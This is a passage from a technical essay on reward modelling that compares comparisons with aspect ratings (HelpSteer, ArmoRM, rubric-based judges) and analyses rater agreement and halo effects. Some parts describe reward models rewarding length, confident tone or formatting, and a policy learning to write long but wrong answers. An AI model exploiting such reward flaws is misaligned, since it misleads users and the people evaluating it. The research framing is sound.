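Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers took the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded about 10 percent of pairs because even those three differed too much. For training they also removed the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.878 in the final set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise follows from keeping the preferences that agreed most.

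Preferences correlated with differences in helpfulness score at 0.90. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, its helpfulness score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4 percent of cases, while slight preferences most often went with a gap of one point. For most pairs, then, the comparison adds little to the ratings. It is useful mainly in close cases, such as the 45.5 percent of equal-score pairs in which annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

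The guidelines explain some of those preferences. Annotators were supposed to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to pick the shorter answer if everything else was equal. None of HelpSteer's five scores is specifically for formatting. In one worked example, two answers explain photosynthesis correctly, and the first is slightly better because of its style, formatting and a few extra facts. A comparison records that difference, which a helpfulness score may miss. But the 45.5 percent figure covers only ties in helpfulness. Some of those pairs may have had different scores for correctness or verbosity, so the figure is stronger evidence against a single coarse rating than against a set of aspect ratings.

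The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how closely the two formats match, because the same people gave both labels in one sitting. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected overall ratings and comparisons independently. They converted the ratings into comparisons and found that the results disagreed with the direct comparisons in 58 percent of 500 pairs judged by people. This figure includes every pair where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and annotators tended to see the mismatched answers as close in quality. But the format sometimes seems to have changed the standard people used. In one case, they rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate answer when they compared the two.

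These mismatches may help explain why Wang and colleagues got poor results from Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons derived from ratings. Subtracting equal scores produces no winner, and unequal scores may favour an answer that the same people would have rejected in a direct comparison.

It is less clear which format reflects what people want. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of label from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, trained reward models on each kind, and used them to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the results, the system built on comparisons beat the original model by 11.2 points and the system built on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated the results, the margins were 4 points for the comparison system and 5 for the ratings system. Each format looked better when the evaluation used that format, but the advantage was much larger for comparisons.

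Comparisons also avoid disagreements about how to use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. The annotators' rankings matched the group's more closely when they compared items in pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated items one at a time (0.71 to 0.87).

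Small preferences may not be stable, however. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first found it much better, but only 58.6 percent if slightly better. The second figure comes from only 29 comparisons. Averaging the judgments of several annotators, as Wang and colleagues did, should remove some of this noise. Anthropic instead dropped the weakest preferences from its data, and OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark similar answers as tied, so both lost some of the fine distinctions that comparisons can provide.

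### Why more comparisons may not reveal the reason

The main objection to overall comparisons is that they don't record the judge's reasons, and collecting more of them doesn't fix this. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then predict the same winners, and another million such pairs won't show which is right. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions can fit the same preference data whatever the sample size, so an accidental feature can look like a real reason. The difference matters once the policy learns to write long answers that are wrong.

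Pairs like the two gas answers, where the shorter one is more accurate, would help resolve the issue. The usual response to the objection is therefore to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's current outputs. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh comparisons, and workers preferred the resulting models.

They had good reason to do this. In an earlier experiment they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy fairly similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. Fresh comparisons of the policy's answers can correct a reward model's errors if judges notice them, but if the judges themselves favour long answers, the new comparisons will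 repeat that mistake.

Another response is that a reward model can learn the reasons from annotators' choices without being given them. Wang and colleagues trained some models to choose between two answers using only annotators' choices, and others using the choices and the annotators' written explanations. The models scored 90.0 on RewardBench without the explanations and 88.1 with them. The researchers suggest that a model can "implicitly learn why" one answer is better, but they caution that they had fewer than 7,000 examples and that the explanations followed no fixed format. A model with a higher RewardBench score could also still be relying on the wrong feature.

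The objection also partly applies to aspect ratings. If the accurate answers in a dataset are always the longer ones, a reward model can learn to predict the correctness score from length, and adding a verbosity score won't reveal the mistake. Both formats need examples of short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones.

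## The case for collecting both and learning how to combine them

Aspect ratings don't show how much each quality matters overall, so the developer has to guess the weights. Overall comparisons don't record why one response was preferred, and the reward model has to infer the reasons. Some researchers therefore use both, training a model on the ratings to score separate qualities and on the comparisons to learn how much each quality counts.

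Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a simple version. A language model scored each answer on 13 aspects, such as factuality, readability and whether the answer was too long. The researchers then fitted one weight per aspect so that the weighted sums predicted people's comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward:

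$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k (s_k^A - s_k^B)}}$$

In a basic version of the fitting procedure, each comparison changes each aspect's weight by $\eta(1-P)$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores on that aspect, where $\eta$ is a step size and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the gas example, answer A scores 2 points higher than B on correctness, the same on coherence, 1 point lower on complexity and 3 points lower on verbosity. If every weight starts at zero, so that $P$ is 0.5, and the step size is 0.1, then picking A changes the weights to 0.1 for correctness, −0.05 for complexity and −0.15 for verbosity. Picking B flips all the signs. It's unclear from one comparison whether the judge favors correctness or brevity, but pairs in which the shorter answer is wrong gradually separate the two.

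Go and colleagues used their aspect-based model to pick the best of 16 answers, and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare that pick with a randomly chosen one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model's picks won 74.2 percent of the time, against 58.8 percent for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. On questions from online forums, the figures were 58.0 and 56.4 percent, too close to show which model was better. One of the 13 aspects was helpfulness, which is nearly an overall rating, so it's unclear how much the narrower aspects contributed.

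### Weights that depend on the prompt

Go and colleagues gave each aspect the same weight for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this is too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, and much less when a user wants help with a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, chooses new weights for each prompt. They built it in four steps:

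1. They took a reward model with 8 billion parameters that four of them had helped to train on overall comparisons in an earlier project. They kept its backbone, the part that turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and froze it so that later training couldn't change it.
2. They added a layer with 19 outputs and trained it to predict ratings from eight datasets. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback supplied five outputs each, and a dataset about code supplied another five. The remaining four cover safety and general quality.
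3. They added a gating network, or gate, which takes the backbone's numbers for the prompt alone and returns 19 weights. No weight can be negative, and they sum to 1.
4. They trained the gate, and nothing else, on about a million comparisons from ten datasets.

To combine the datasets in the second step, the researchers rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Most answers had ratings from only one dataset, so the training loss ignored missing ratings. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate outputs because different judges had scored them under different guidelines.

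If $g_k(x)$ is the gate's weight for aspect $k$ on prompt $x$, the reward for answer $y$ is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y)$$

The scores $s_k$ include a correction for verbosity. The gate's training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but multiplies the difference between two rewards by a learned number that starts at 100. Without this multiplier, a difference of 0.03 would imply only a 51 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, however sure the judges were. Multiplying by 100 raises that chance to 95 percent.

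To see what the gate does, imagine two prompts that involve the same sum. One is a school exercise: how many 500 mg tablets make 4,000 mg? The other comes from someone with liver disease who wants to take 4,000 mg of a painkiller today and asks how many tablets that is. A bare answer says "Eight." A cautious answer says that the sum comes to eight, but that liver disease can lower the safe dose and the user should ask a pharmacist first. Suppose the bare answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the cautious answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With some plausible weights, the rewards are:

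| Prompt | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Bare answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| School exercise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The cautious answer wins whenever safety has more than a third of the weight. In practice the aspect scores would change too, since they depend on the prompt as well as the answer, but holding them fixed shows what the gate adds. If judges tend to choose the safer answer to prompts like this one, training raises the weight on safety for similar prompts, without anyone having to label them as medical or write a rule for them.

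This partly answers the objection to fixed weights, since a gate can weight attributes differently for high-stakes tasks, as OpenAI told its contractors to do. But all answers to one prompt still share one set of weights, so a gate over helpfulness and safety would still fail on the blocked-drain example, where both pairs of answers responded to the same question.

### What ArmoRM gained, and from what

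ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. A reward model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The scores by category show where the improvement came from:

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Difficult chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
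| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test ArmoRM's changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much of its gain came from the separate aspects. ArmoRM also had 585,000 rated examples, a million comparisons for the gate, and the length correction. The added data included ratings of code and 80,000 comparisons from a dataset about steps in mathematical reasoning, which could account for much of the gain in the reasoning category.

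ArmoRM's backbone was frozen, and each of the 19 outputs is a weighted sum of the backbone's numbers, so for any one prompt the final reward is also a weighted sum of them. The information that ArmoRM used to judge difficult pairs was therefore already in the backbone, but the original model's single output didn't make good use of it. A useful control would be to train a new single output on the same frozen backbone, using the gate's million comparisons. If that model also scored 89, the aspect ratings would have made the reward easier to interpret without making it more accurate.

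Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looked at which parts of the network contribute most to ArmoRM's reward. The top ten parts for different categories, such as safety and correctness, overlapped less in ArmoRM (0.50 to 0.58 on average, where 1 is identical) than in Skywork, a reward model with a single output (0.88). Any specialisation inside ArmoRM's backbone must have come from earlier training on overall comparisons rather than from training on aspects, because ArmoRM's training never changed the backbone. Nadaf also found that a part's measured contribution poorly predicted the effect of replacing its activity.

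### Ratings first, then comparisons

The HelpSteer2-Preference experiments kept the prompts and answers the same, which makes them a cleaner test of combining two kinds of label. Wang and colleagues first trained a model with 70 billion parameters to predict the helpfulness rating of each answer from 0 to 4. They then continued training the whole model on comparisons, counting strong preferences more heavily:

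$$L = -m \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

$m$ is 1 if annotators found the chosen answer slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. If the model scores the rejected answer 1 point of reward above the chosen one, the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one, so training corrects the more serious mistake more strongly. This is much like showing the model a strong preference three times.

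An older method of using preference strength requires the chosen answer to lead by at least $m$ points. If annotators strongly prefer an answer and the model already puts it ahead by 1 point, this method gives a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted version. The larger loss may cause training to disturb a prediction that was already right.

The two-stage model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0, and weighted comparisons alone gave 92.7. The gain is small, and several variants suggest that it depends on the details:

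| Change to the two-stage model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Ignore the strength of preferences | 92.7 |
| Require a lead of $m$ points | 93.0 |
| Replace the comparisons with ones derived from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Train on comparisons first, then ratings | 92.2 |
| Keep pairs on which annotators disagreed widely | 92.7 |
| Remove prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 |

The derived comparisons produced no improvement over the ratings alone, which supports the idea that direct comparisons contain information the ratings lack. Training order also matters. Wang and colleagues think Bradley–Terry training is a bad starting point for predicting scores from 0 to 4 because its rewards can range from about −35 to 5. Discarding the pairs with wide disagreement made more difference (1.0 points) than adding the comparisons to the ratings (0.7 points). Without the 42 prompts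 that might have overlapped with the test, the lead over ratings alone falls to 0.3 points, but the researchers didn't report rerunning the ratings-only model without those prompts.

The first stage used only helpfulness, which is an overall rating. The result therefore supports combining ratings with comparisons, but it isn't evidence for combining aspect ratings with overall judgments. Wang and colleagues didn't report a two-stage model that began with all five HelpSteer scores.

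Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that combination in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained one backbone on both kinds of label at the same time, with one output learning from comparisons and the others learning HelpSteer2's five scores. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, the comparison output scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a model trained on comparisons alone. The average of the aspect outputs scored 65.4, against 55.8 for a model trained on the aspect ratings alone.

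Each kind of label seems to have helped the other, although the joint model also had more training data than either model it was compared with. The five scores include helpfulness, so a fair control would add only that score to the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also built an 8-billion-parameter version with an ArmoRM-style gate. It matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main RewardBench categories, using 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,000. That suggests ArmoRM didn't need most of its ratings, though the two models also used different comparison data.

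### Learning the criteria as well as the weights

ArmoRM can only weigh aspects that people have already rated. Several methods from 2026 derive the criteria from comparisons instead. *CDRRM* (2026) writes criteria by contrasting chosen answers with rejected ones, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does something similar for models that work with images as well as text. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric and another to judge with it, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded comparison.

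In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) look for criteria that separate close answers. They argue that a model asked to write a rubric usually lists generic virtues such as clarity and completeness, which two good answers may share. So they showed a language model both answers in a comparison and asked what distinguished the better one. They built a bank of about 1,000 criteria this way from some 35,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset.

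For each criterion, an AI judge decides whether each answer passes and which answer does better. A pass against a fail counts for 1 point, and the direct preference adds or subtracts 0.25, so the result $z_i$ runs from −1.25 to 1.25. A small network selects criteria that suit the prompt and gives each a share $\alpha_i(x)$. Every criterion also has a general weight $w_i$ that applies to all prompts. The first answer's lead is then

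$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

The researchers fit the shares and weights by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, with $F$ as the difference in reward, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria. They then look for pairs that the system gets wrong or barely gets right, have a model write plausible but worse answers to the same prompts, and derive new criteria from these hard cases. They also prune criteria that rarely help. After three rounds they freeze the bank, and the system uses six criteria for each new prompt.

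Suppose it selects three for the gas question, and the products of share and weight are 0.6 for naming the right gases, 0.1 for giving background and 0.1 for reading smoothly. The short, correct answer wins on accuracy (+1.25), loses on background (−1.25), and reads smoothly enough to pass but less smoothly than the long answer (−0.25). The weighted sum is 0.75 − 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.6, so the short answer wins. With equal weights, the results would sum to −0.25, and the long answer with the error would win.

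Sun and colleagues tested the method on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs selected because surface features tend to mislead judges. The same AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced these results:

| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge for each prompt | 59.0 |
| Selected from the bank, equal weights | 64.3 |
| Selected from the bank, learned weights | 82.8 |
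| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1 |

Two differences may explain why equal weights lost 18.5 points here, when Dawes found that they usually do well. Dawes used a few measures that experts had picked as sensible predictors, while a bank of machine-written criteria may contain many that matter only slightly. Sun and colleagues also switched to equal weights after training a selector to choose criteria for use with the learned weights. A selector trained for equal weights from the start might have lost less.

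The advantage almost disappears on broader tests. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and another benchmark, the judge averaged 87.2 with the criteria and 87.0 without them, while a Skywork reward model averaged 90.3. On RewardBench's safety questions, the criteria lowered the judge's accuracy from 91.4 to 82.8. Sun and colleagues haven't yet used the method to train a policy.

### Whether learned weights bring back the judges' biases

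One objection is that the weights come from the same overall judgments whose hidden reasons caused the original problem. In the gas example, each judge who picks B for its length raises the weight on verbosity and lowers the weight on correctness.

How much harm this does depends on whether the attribute that biases judges has its own score. Suppose judges add 0.5 to an answer's reward for each point of verbosity, purely out of bias. With enough varied pairs, the fitted weight on verbosity will include the full 0.5, but the developer can see it and remove it.

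Now suppose judges add 0.5 for each point of confidence in an answer's tone, but nobody has scored confidence. If an answer that leads by 1 point on coherence always leads by 0.8 points on confidence, the weight on coherence will be 0.4 too high. The developer would see this as a reasonable concern for coherence. Setting the weight to zero would remove the bias, but also any credit that coherence deserves.

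Unmeasured biases of this kind are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It traced reward models' reliance on these features partly to imbalances in their training comparisons. In tests of these features, the models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4 percent of the time, so they don't merely reproduce the judges' preferences. Experiments in *BA-DPO* (2026) found that correcting for length did not remove a bias on a second attribute.

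A bias can spread through several of a reward model's scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's outputs were highly correlated with verbosity. Because the gate's weights can't be negative, any mixture of those outputs would have favoured long answers, so the researchers added the length correction. They made no similar correction for other biases. In Nadaf's tests, which used only two pairs of answers for each feature, ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident and heavily formatted answers, while Skywork gave them lower scores. ArmoRM also gave flattery much lower scores, although none of its 19 outputs measures it, so a bias in human comparisons doesn't always reach the final reward.

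Learning the criteria from comparisons is another way to introduce bias. A comparison doesn't show which criteria the winner met, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a model that proposes criteria has to guess the judges' reasons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their bank inherits any systematic biases of the AI judge and leans towards presentation. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised statement because none of them covered whether the answer had done the task. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) avoids part of this problem by finding features in the text without using preferences, though it still fits the weights to comparisons. With the same number of features, it performed about as well as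 Go and colleagues' hand-written list.

A defender can reply that a model limited to a short list of aspects has fewer ways to learn odd preferences. Go and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate model on each half. The two models' scores agreed much more closely than those of two ordinary reward models, even on answers that one model had picked as the best of 256. This shows that a model with 14 weights (13 aspects plus length) is less sensitive to chance features of its data. The two models could still share a bias, since a preference for long answers would appear in both halves. Go and colleagues found length useful for predicting preferences on the forum questions. ArmoRM's gate has roughly six million parameters, which give it far more ways to learn a bias. A developer can read its 19 weights for any one prompt but can't easily check the rule that produces them.

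Better comparisons would help. The written guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference may have kept some biases out of its comparisons. When a language model classified the annotators' explanations, 61.4 percent mentioned correctness, 23.6 percent mentioned verbosity, and only 1.4 percent mentioned agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style. People may not notice or admit such influences, so the true share could be higher. Fitting 14 weights takes far fewer comparisons than training a whole reward model, so a developer could afford to have experts check the facts in each pair before choosing. A gate with millions of parameters would need many more comparisons, so the developer would probably have to use cheaper ones.

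## Whether raters judge the aspects independently

A rule that combines aspect scores can trade one aspect against another only if raters score them differently. HelpSteer's annotators gave each answer five scores, but an annotator could base all five on a single overall opinion of the answer.

Annotators' scores for correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated, at 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Coherence was less correlated with helpfulness, at 0.63 and 0.50, and the correlations for complexity and verbosity were 0.26 or less in both datasets. Annotators didn't give every aspect the same score, so the doubt is mainly about whether they judged correctness independently of helpfulness.

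Wang and colleagues found that a weighted sum of HelpSteer's four aspect scores explained 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7 percent (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three aspects together added about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so it could add this little only if it was also highly correlated with correctness, at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

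In HelpSteer2, a second score can add even less. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so helpfulness predicts all but 11 percent of the variance in correctness, with a typical error of 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Some of that 11 percent comes from careless or inconsistent rating, and the rest comes from answers that deserve different scores, such as a true sentence that doesn't do what the user asked.

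Wang and colleagues have an innocent explanation for the higher figure. Stronger models wrote the answers in HelpSteer2, and nearly all of them were coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), so helpfulness depended on factual quality. The definitions also overlap, because HelpSteer's correctness includes completeness, and an answer with no errors and nothing missing is usually helpful.

### Real overlap and the halo effect

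A less innocent explanation is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer, or one of its qualities, influences the ratings of its other qualities. A correlation can't separate this from qualities that really occur together. To see why, write each score $s$ as the true quality $t$ plus an error $e$. The covariance of two scores, which determines their correlation, then has four parts:

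$$\text{Cov}(s_1,s_2)=\text{Cov}(t_1,t_2)+\text{Cov}(e_1,e_2)+\text{Cov}(e_1,t_2)+\text{Cov}(t_1,e_2)$$

The first part is real overlap between the qualities, since a good model tends to write answers that are both correct and clear. The second is large if a rater who happens to like an answer raises both scores. The last two measure how much one quality affects the score for another, as when clear prose makes a false answer look true. If one person gives both scores, we can calculate only the sum of these parts from the data.

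Giving each aspect to different people removes most of the second part, because one person's mood or first impression can no longer affect both scores. It doesn't remove leakage, since clear prose can still influence someone who scores only correctness. One way to detect leakage is to make the prose clumsier without changing any claim and check whether the correctness score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that tests of AI judges also need edits that should change the verdict. Without them, a judge who gave every answer a 3 would pass.

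### How confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used versions of both designs. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5.

The people who checked for errors also gave an overall rating. In almost every case, errors correlated more strongly with these ratings than with those from the group that rated only overall quality. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people give more weight to errors they have just searched for. In the overall-only group, a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer did. HelpSteer's annotators also gave all their scores together, which may account for some of the correlation of 0.85.

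The researchers also showed annotators some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but no less accurate. Annotators correctly rated these answers lower for relevance, and they didn't report more repetition or formatting errors. But they did report more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

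In a further experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
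| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders by error rate. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in cautious answers, which actually had the fewest, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles (the other two used simple and complex language), so each of their percentages comes from about 60 answers at most. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' error rate for assertive answers was less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, a gap that chance or a stricter standard seems unlikely to explain.

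A separate label for factual accuracy therefore doesn't help much if annotators don't check the facts. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that confident answers contain fewer errors. Using different people for each aspect wouldn't fix this, because they would all read the same confident prose. More time might help. The instructions suggested using Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates imply that workers spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers. Wu and colleagues' workers spent about six minutes on one answer and had the relevant passages in front of them.

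### Agreement between raters

Wu and colleagues reported agreement between workers as raw percentages. Researchers often adjust such figures for chance using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if raters guessed at the same overall rates. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For missing information, $p_o$ is 0.85 and $p_e$ is 0.625, so kappa is 0.60. If faults were as common in the double-labelled answers as in the training data, kappa was about 0.66 for irrelevance and at most about 0.8 for factual error.

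HelpSteer2 used a version of kappa that counts a disagreement between 0 and 4 as much worse than one between 3 and 4. Its figures rose as the researchers cleaned the data:

| Score | First collection | Gain from clearer guidance and checks | Gain from the last filter | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
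| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Kappa depends on how much the scores vary as well as how often raters agree, so a lower kappa for coherence than for helpfulness doesn't necessarily mean that people agree much less about coherence. Suppose two raters agree on 86 percent of answers and use only two scores. If each gives half the answers the higher score, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.72. If each gives 90 percent of them the higher score, chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.22. Coherence in HelpSteer2 is close to the second case, because most answers scored near the maximum.

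Removing outliers makes comparisons between datasets harder still. When the first three annotators disagreed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other. Scores of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 would become 3, 4 and 4, which look like near-consensus. The vendor also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, about half of all annotations were removed.

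Agreement on the overall comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.878 after filtering, higher than for any of the ratings, but this may only be because the comparisons were filtered more strictly. The figures from before filtering are fairer to compare, though they still come from different scales. Before filtering, annotators agreed about equally well on helpfulness (0.465), correctness (0.472) and which answer was better (0.489), and less well on the other aspects. This gives little support to Wu and colleagues' view that people agree more on aspects than on comparisons. However, their aspects were yes-or-no questions about marked faults, which may be easier to agree on than ratings on a five-point scale.

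HelpSteer2's last filter removed answers on which annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, regardless of their other scores. Agreement on helpfulness rose by 0.085, as expected, but agreement on correctness rose almost as much, by 0.078. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. So annotators who disagreed about an answer's helpfulness tended to disagree about its correctness too, which may mean that the two ratings share errors.

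A rough calculation points the same way. If two annotators' helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.79, the average of three annotators should have a correlation with the average of three new ones of

$$\frac{3\times 0.79}{1+2\times 0.79}\approx 0.92$$

Correctness has the same kappa, 0.79. If annotators' errors on the two scores were unrelated, the correlation between the averaged scores could hardly exceed 0.92, even if both measured exactly the same quality. The actual correlation was 0.94. The 0.92 limit is approximate because it treats kappa as a correlation, but the filtering probably inflated kappa, so the true limit was probably lower.

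Shared errors can also arise without a halo effect. An annotator who misses a false statement will score correctness too high, and may then reasonably score helpfulness too high as well. This affects training in much the same way as a halo effect, because both scores reflect the same mistake.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because workers who all trust the same confident answer will agree with one another even if the answer is wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on another chance-corrected measure, which the researchers considered good.

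### One call or several for AI raters

AI raters are easier to test than human raters because a developer can have a model score all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. In separate calls, the model doesn't have access to its other scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether LLM judges score Brazilian exam essays independently on each of the five official criteria. Most of the correlation between scores on such criteria is real, since good writers tend to do well on all of them. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The measure of halo is how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores correlate across criteria.

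When six cheaper models scored all the criteria in one call, the median leftover correlation was 0.31. When each criterion had its own call, the median fell to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli ran this test after the planned study. Lower correlation doesn't by itself mean better scores, because adding random noise to each score would also reduce it.

It is unclear whether AI judges show more halo than people. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different essays and criteria for people and models, the models appeared to show slightly more. A later comparison that used the same English essays for both reversed this result, and no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Adding the models' scores to the analysis raised the human figures from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, so halo figures from different studies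 can't be compared directly.

Other experiments measured accuracy, with mixed results:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two fairly small models check answers to medical and scientific questions. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and in seven of eight it also made the verdicts less repeatable. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models.
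- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels. Combining several criteria usually cost little accuracy on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens. It often cost a lot on records of AI agents' coding work, which averaged 49,000.
- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three newer models both ways on nine sets of human-labelled texts, including HelpSteer2. Individual accuracy figures changed, but the main conclusions didn't.

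Separate calls thus seem most useful for weaker judges and very long material. The losses in the first two studies may have little to do with halo, since a model checking twenty criteria in a long record can overlook something.

Rating each aspect in a separate call also can't stop one aspect of a text from influencing the score for another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect of a text, and had people check the effects. AI judges still confused the criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed about 12,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o on five criteria. Scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly followed a single underlying factor, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between correctness and style. Scores for safety and conciseness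 were largely separate. Without edits that target one aspect at a time, nobody can tell how much of the 0.8 correlation exists in the answers themselves, but it would be surprising if correct answers were so consistently the more stylish ones.

AI judges can share these errors, too. On Rao and Callison-Burch's HelpSteer2 sample, four AI judges had an average agreement of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels. Always guessing the same scores gave an exact match with the labels 60 percent of the time, while the best of the three language models reached 54.6 percent when it judged one criterion at a time. The human labels also contain errors, so the models' mistakes don't fully explain the low figure. Still, additional AI judges would mostly repeat the same judgments.

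### Whether reward models represent the aspects separately

Even if the labels are distinct, a reward model might merge them. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, introduced MRMBench to test whether reward models represent harmlessness and the five qualities that HelpSteer's annotators scored. They froze each reward model and took the list of numbers it computes just before its final score. They trained a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether people had rated an answer high or low on one quality. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model contains information about that quality.

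No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. One of the best, trained from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 79.6 percent on the easier version of the test, compared with 75.2 percent for the same language model without reward training. Harmlessness improved most, from 80.4 to 90.9, while the other five qualities rose by 2 to 5 points. Most of the information was therefore already in the language model before reward training.

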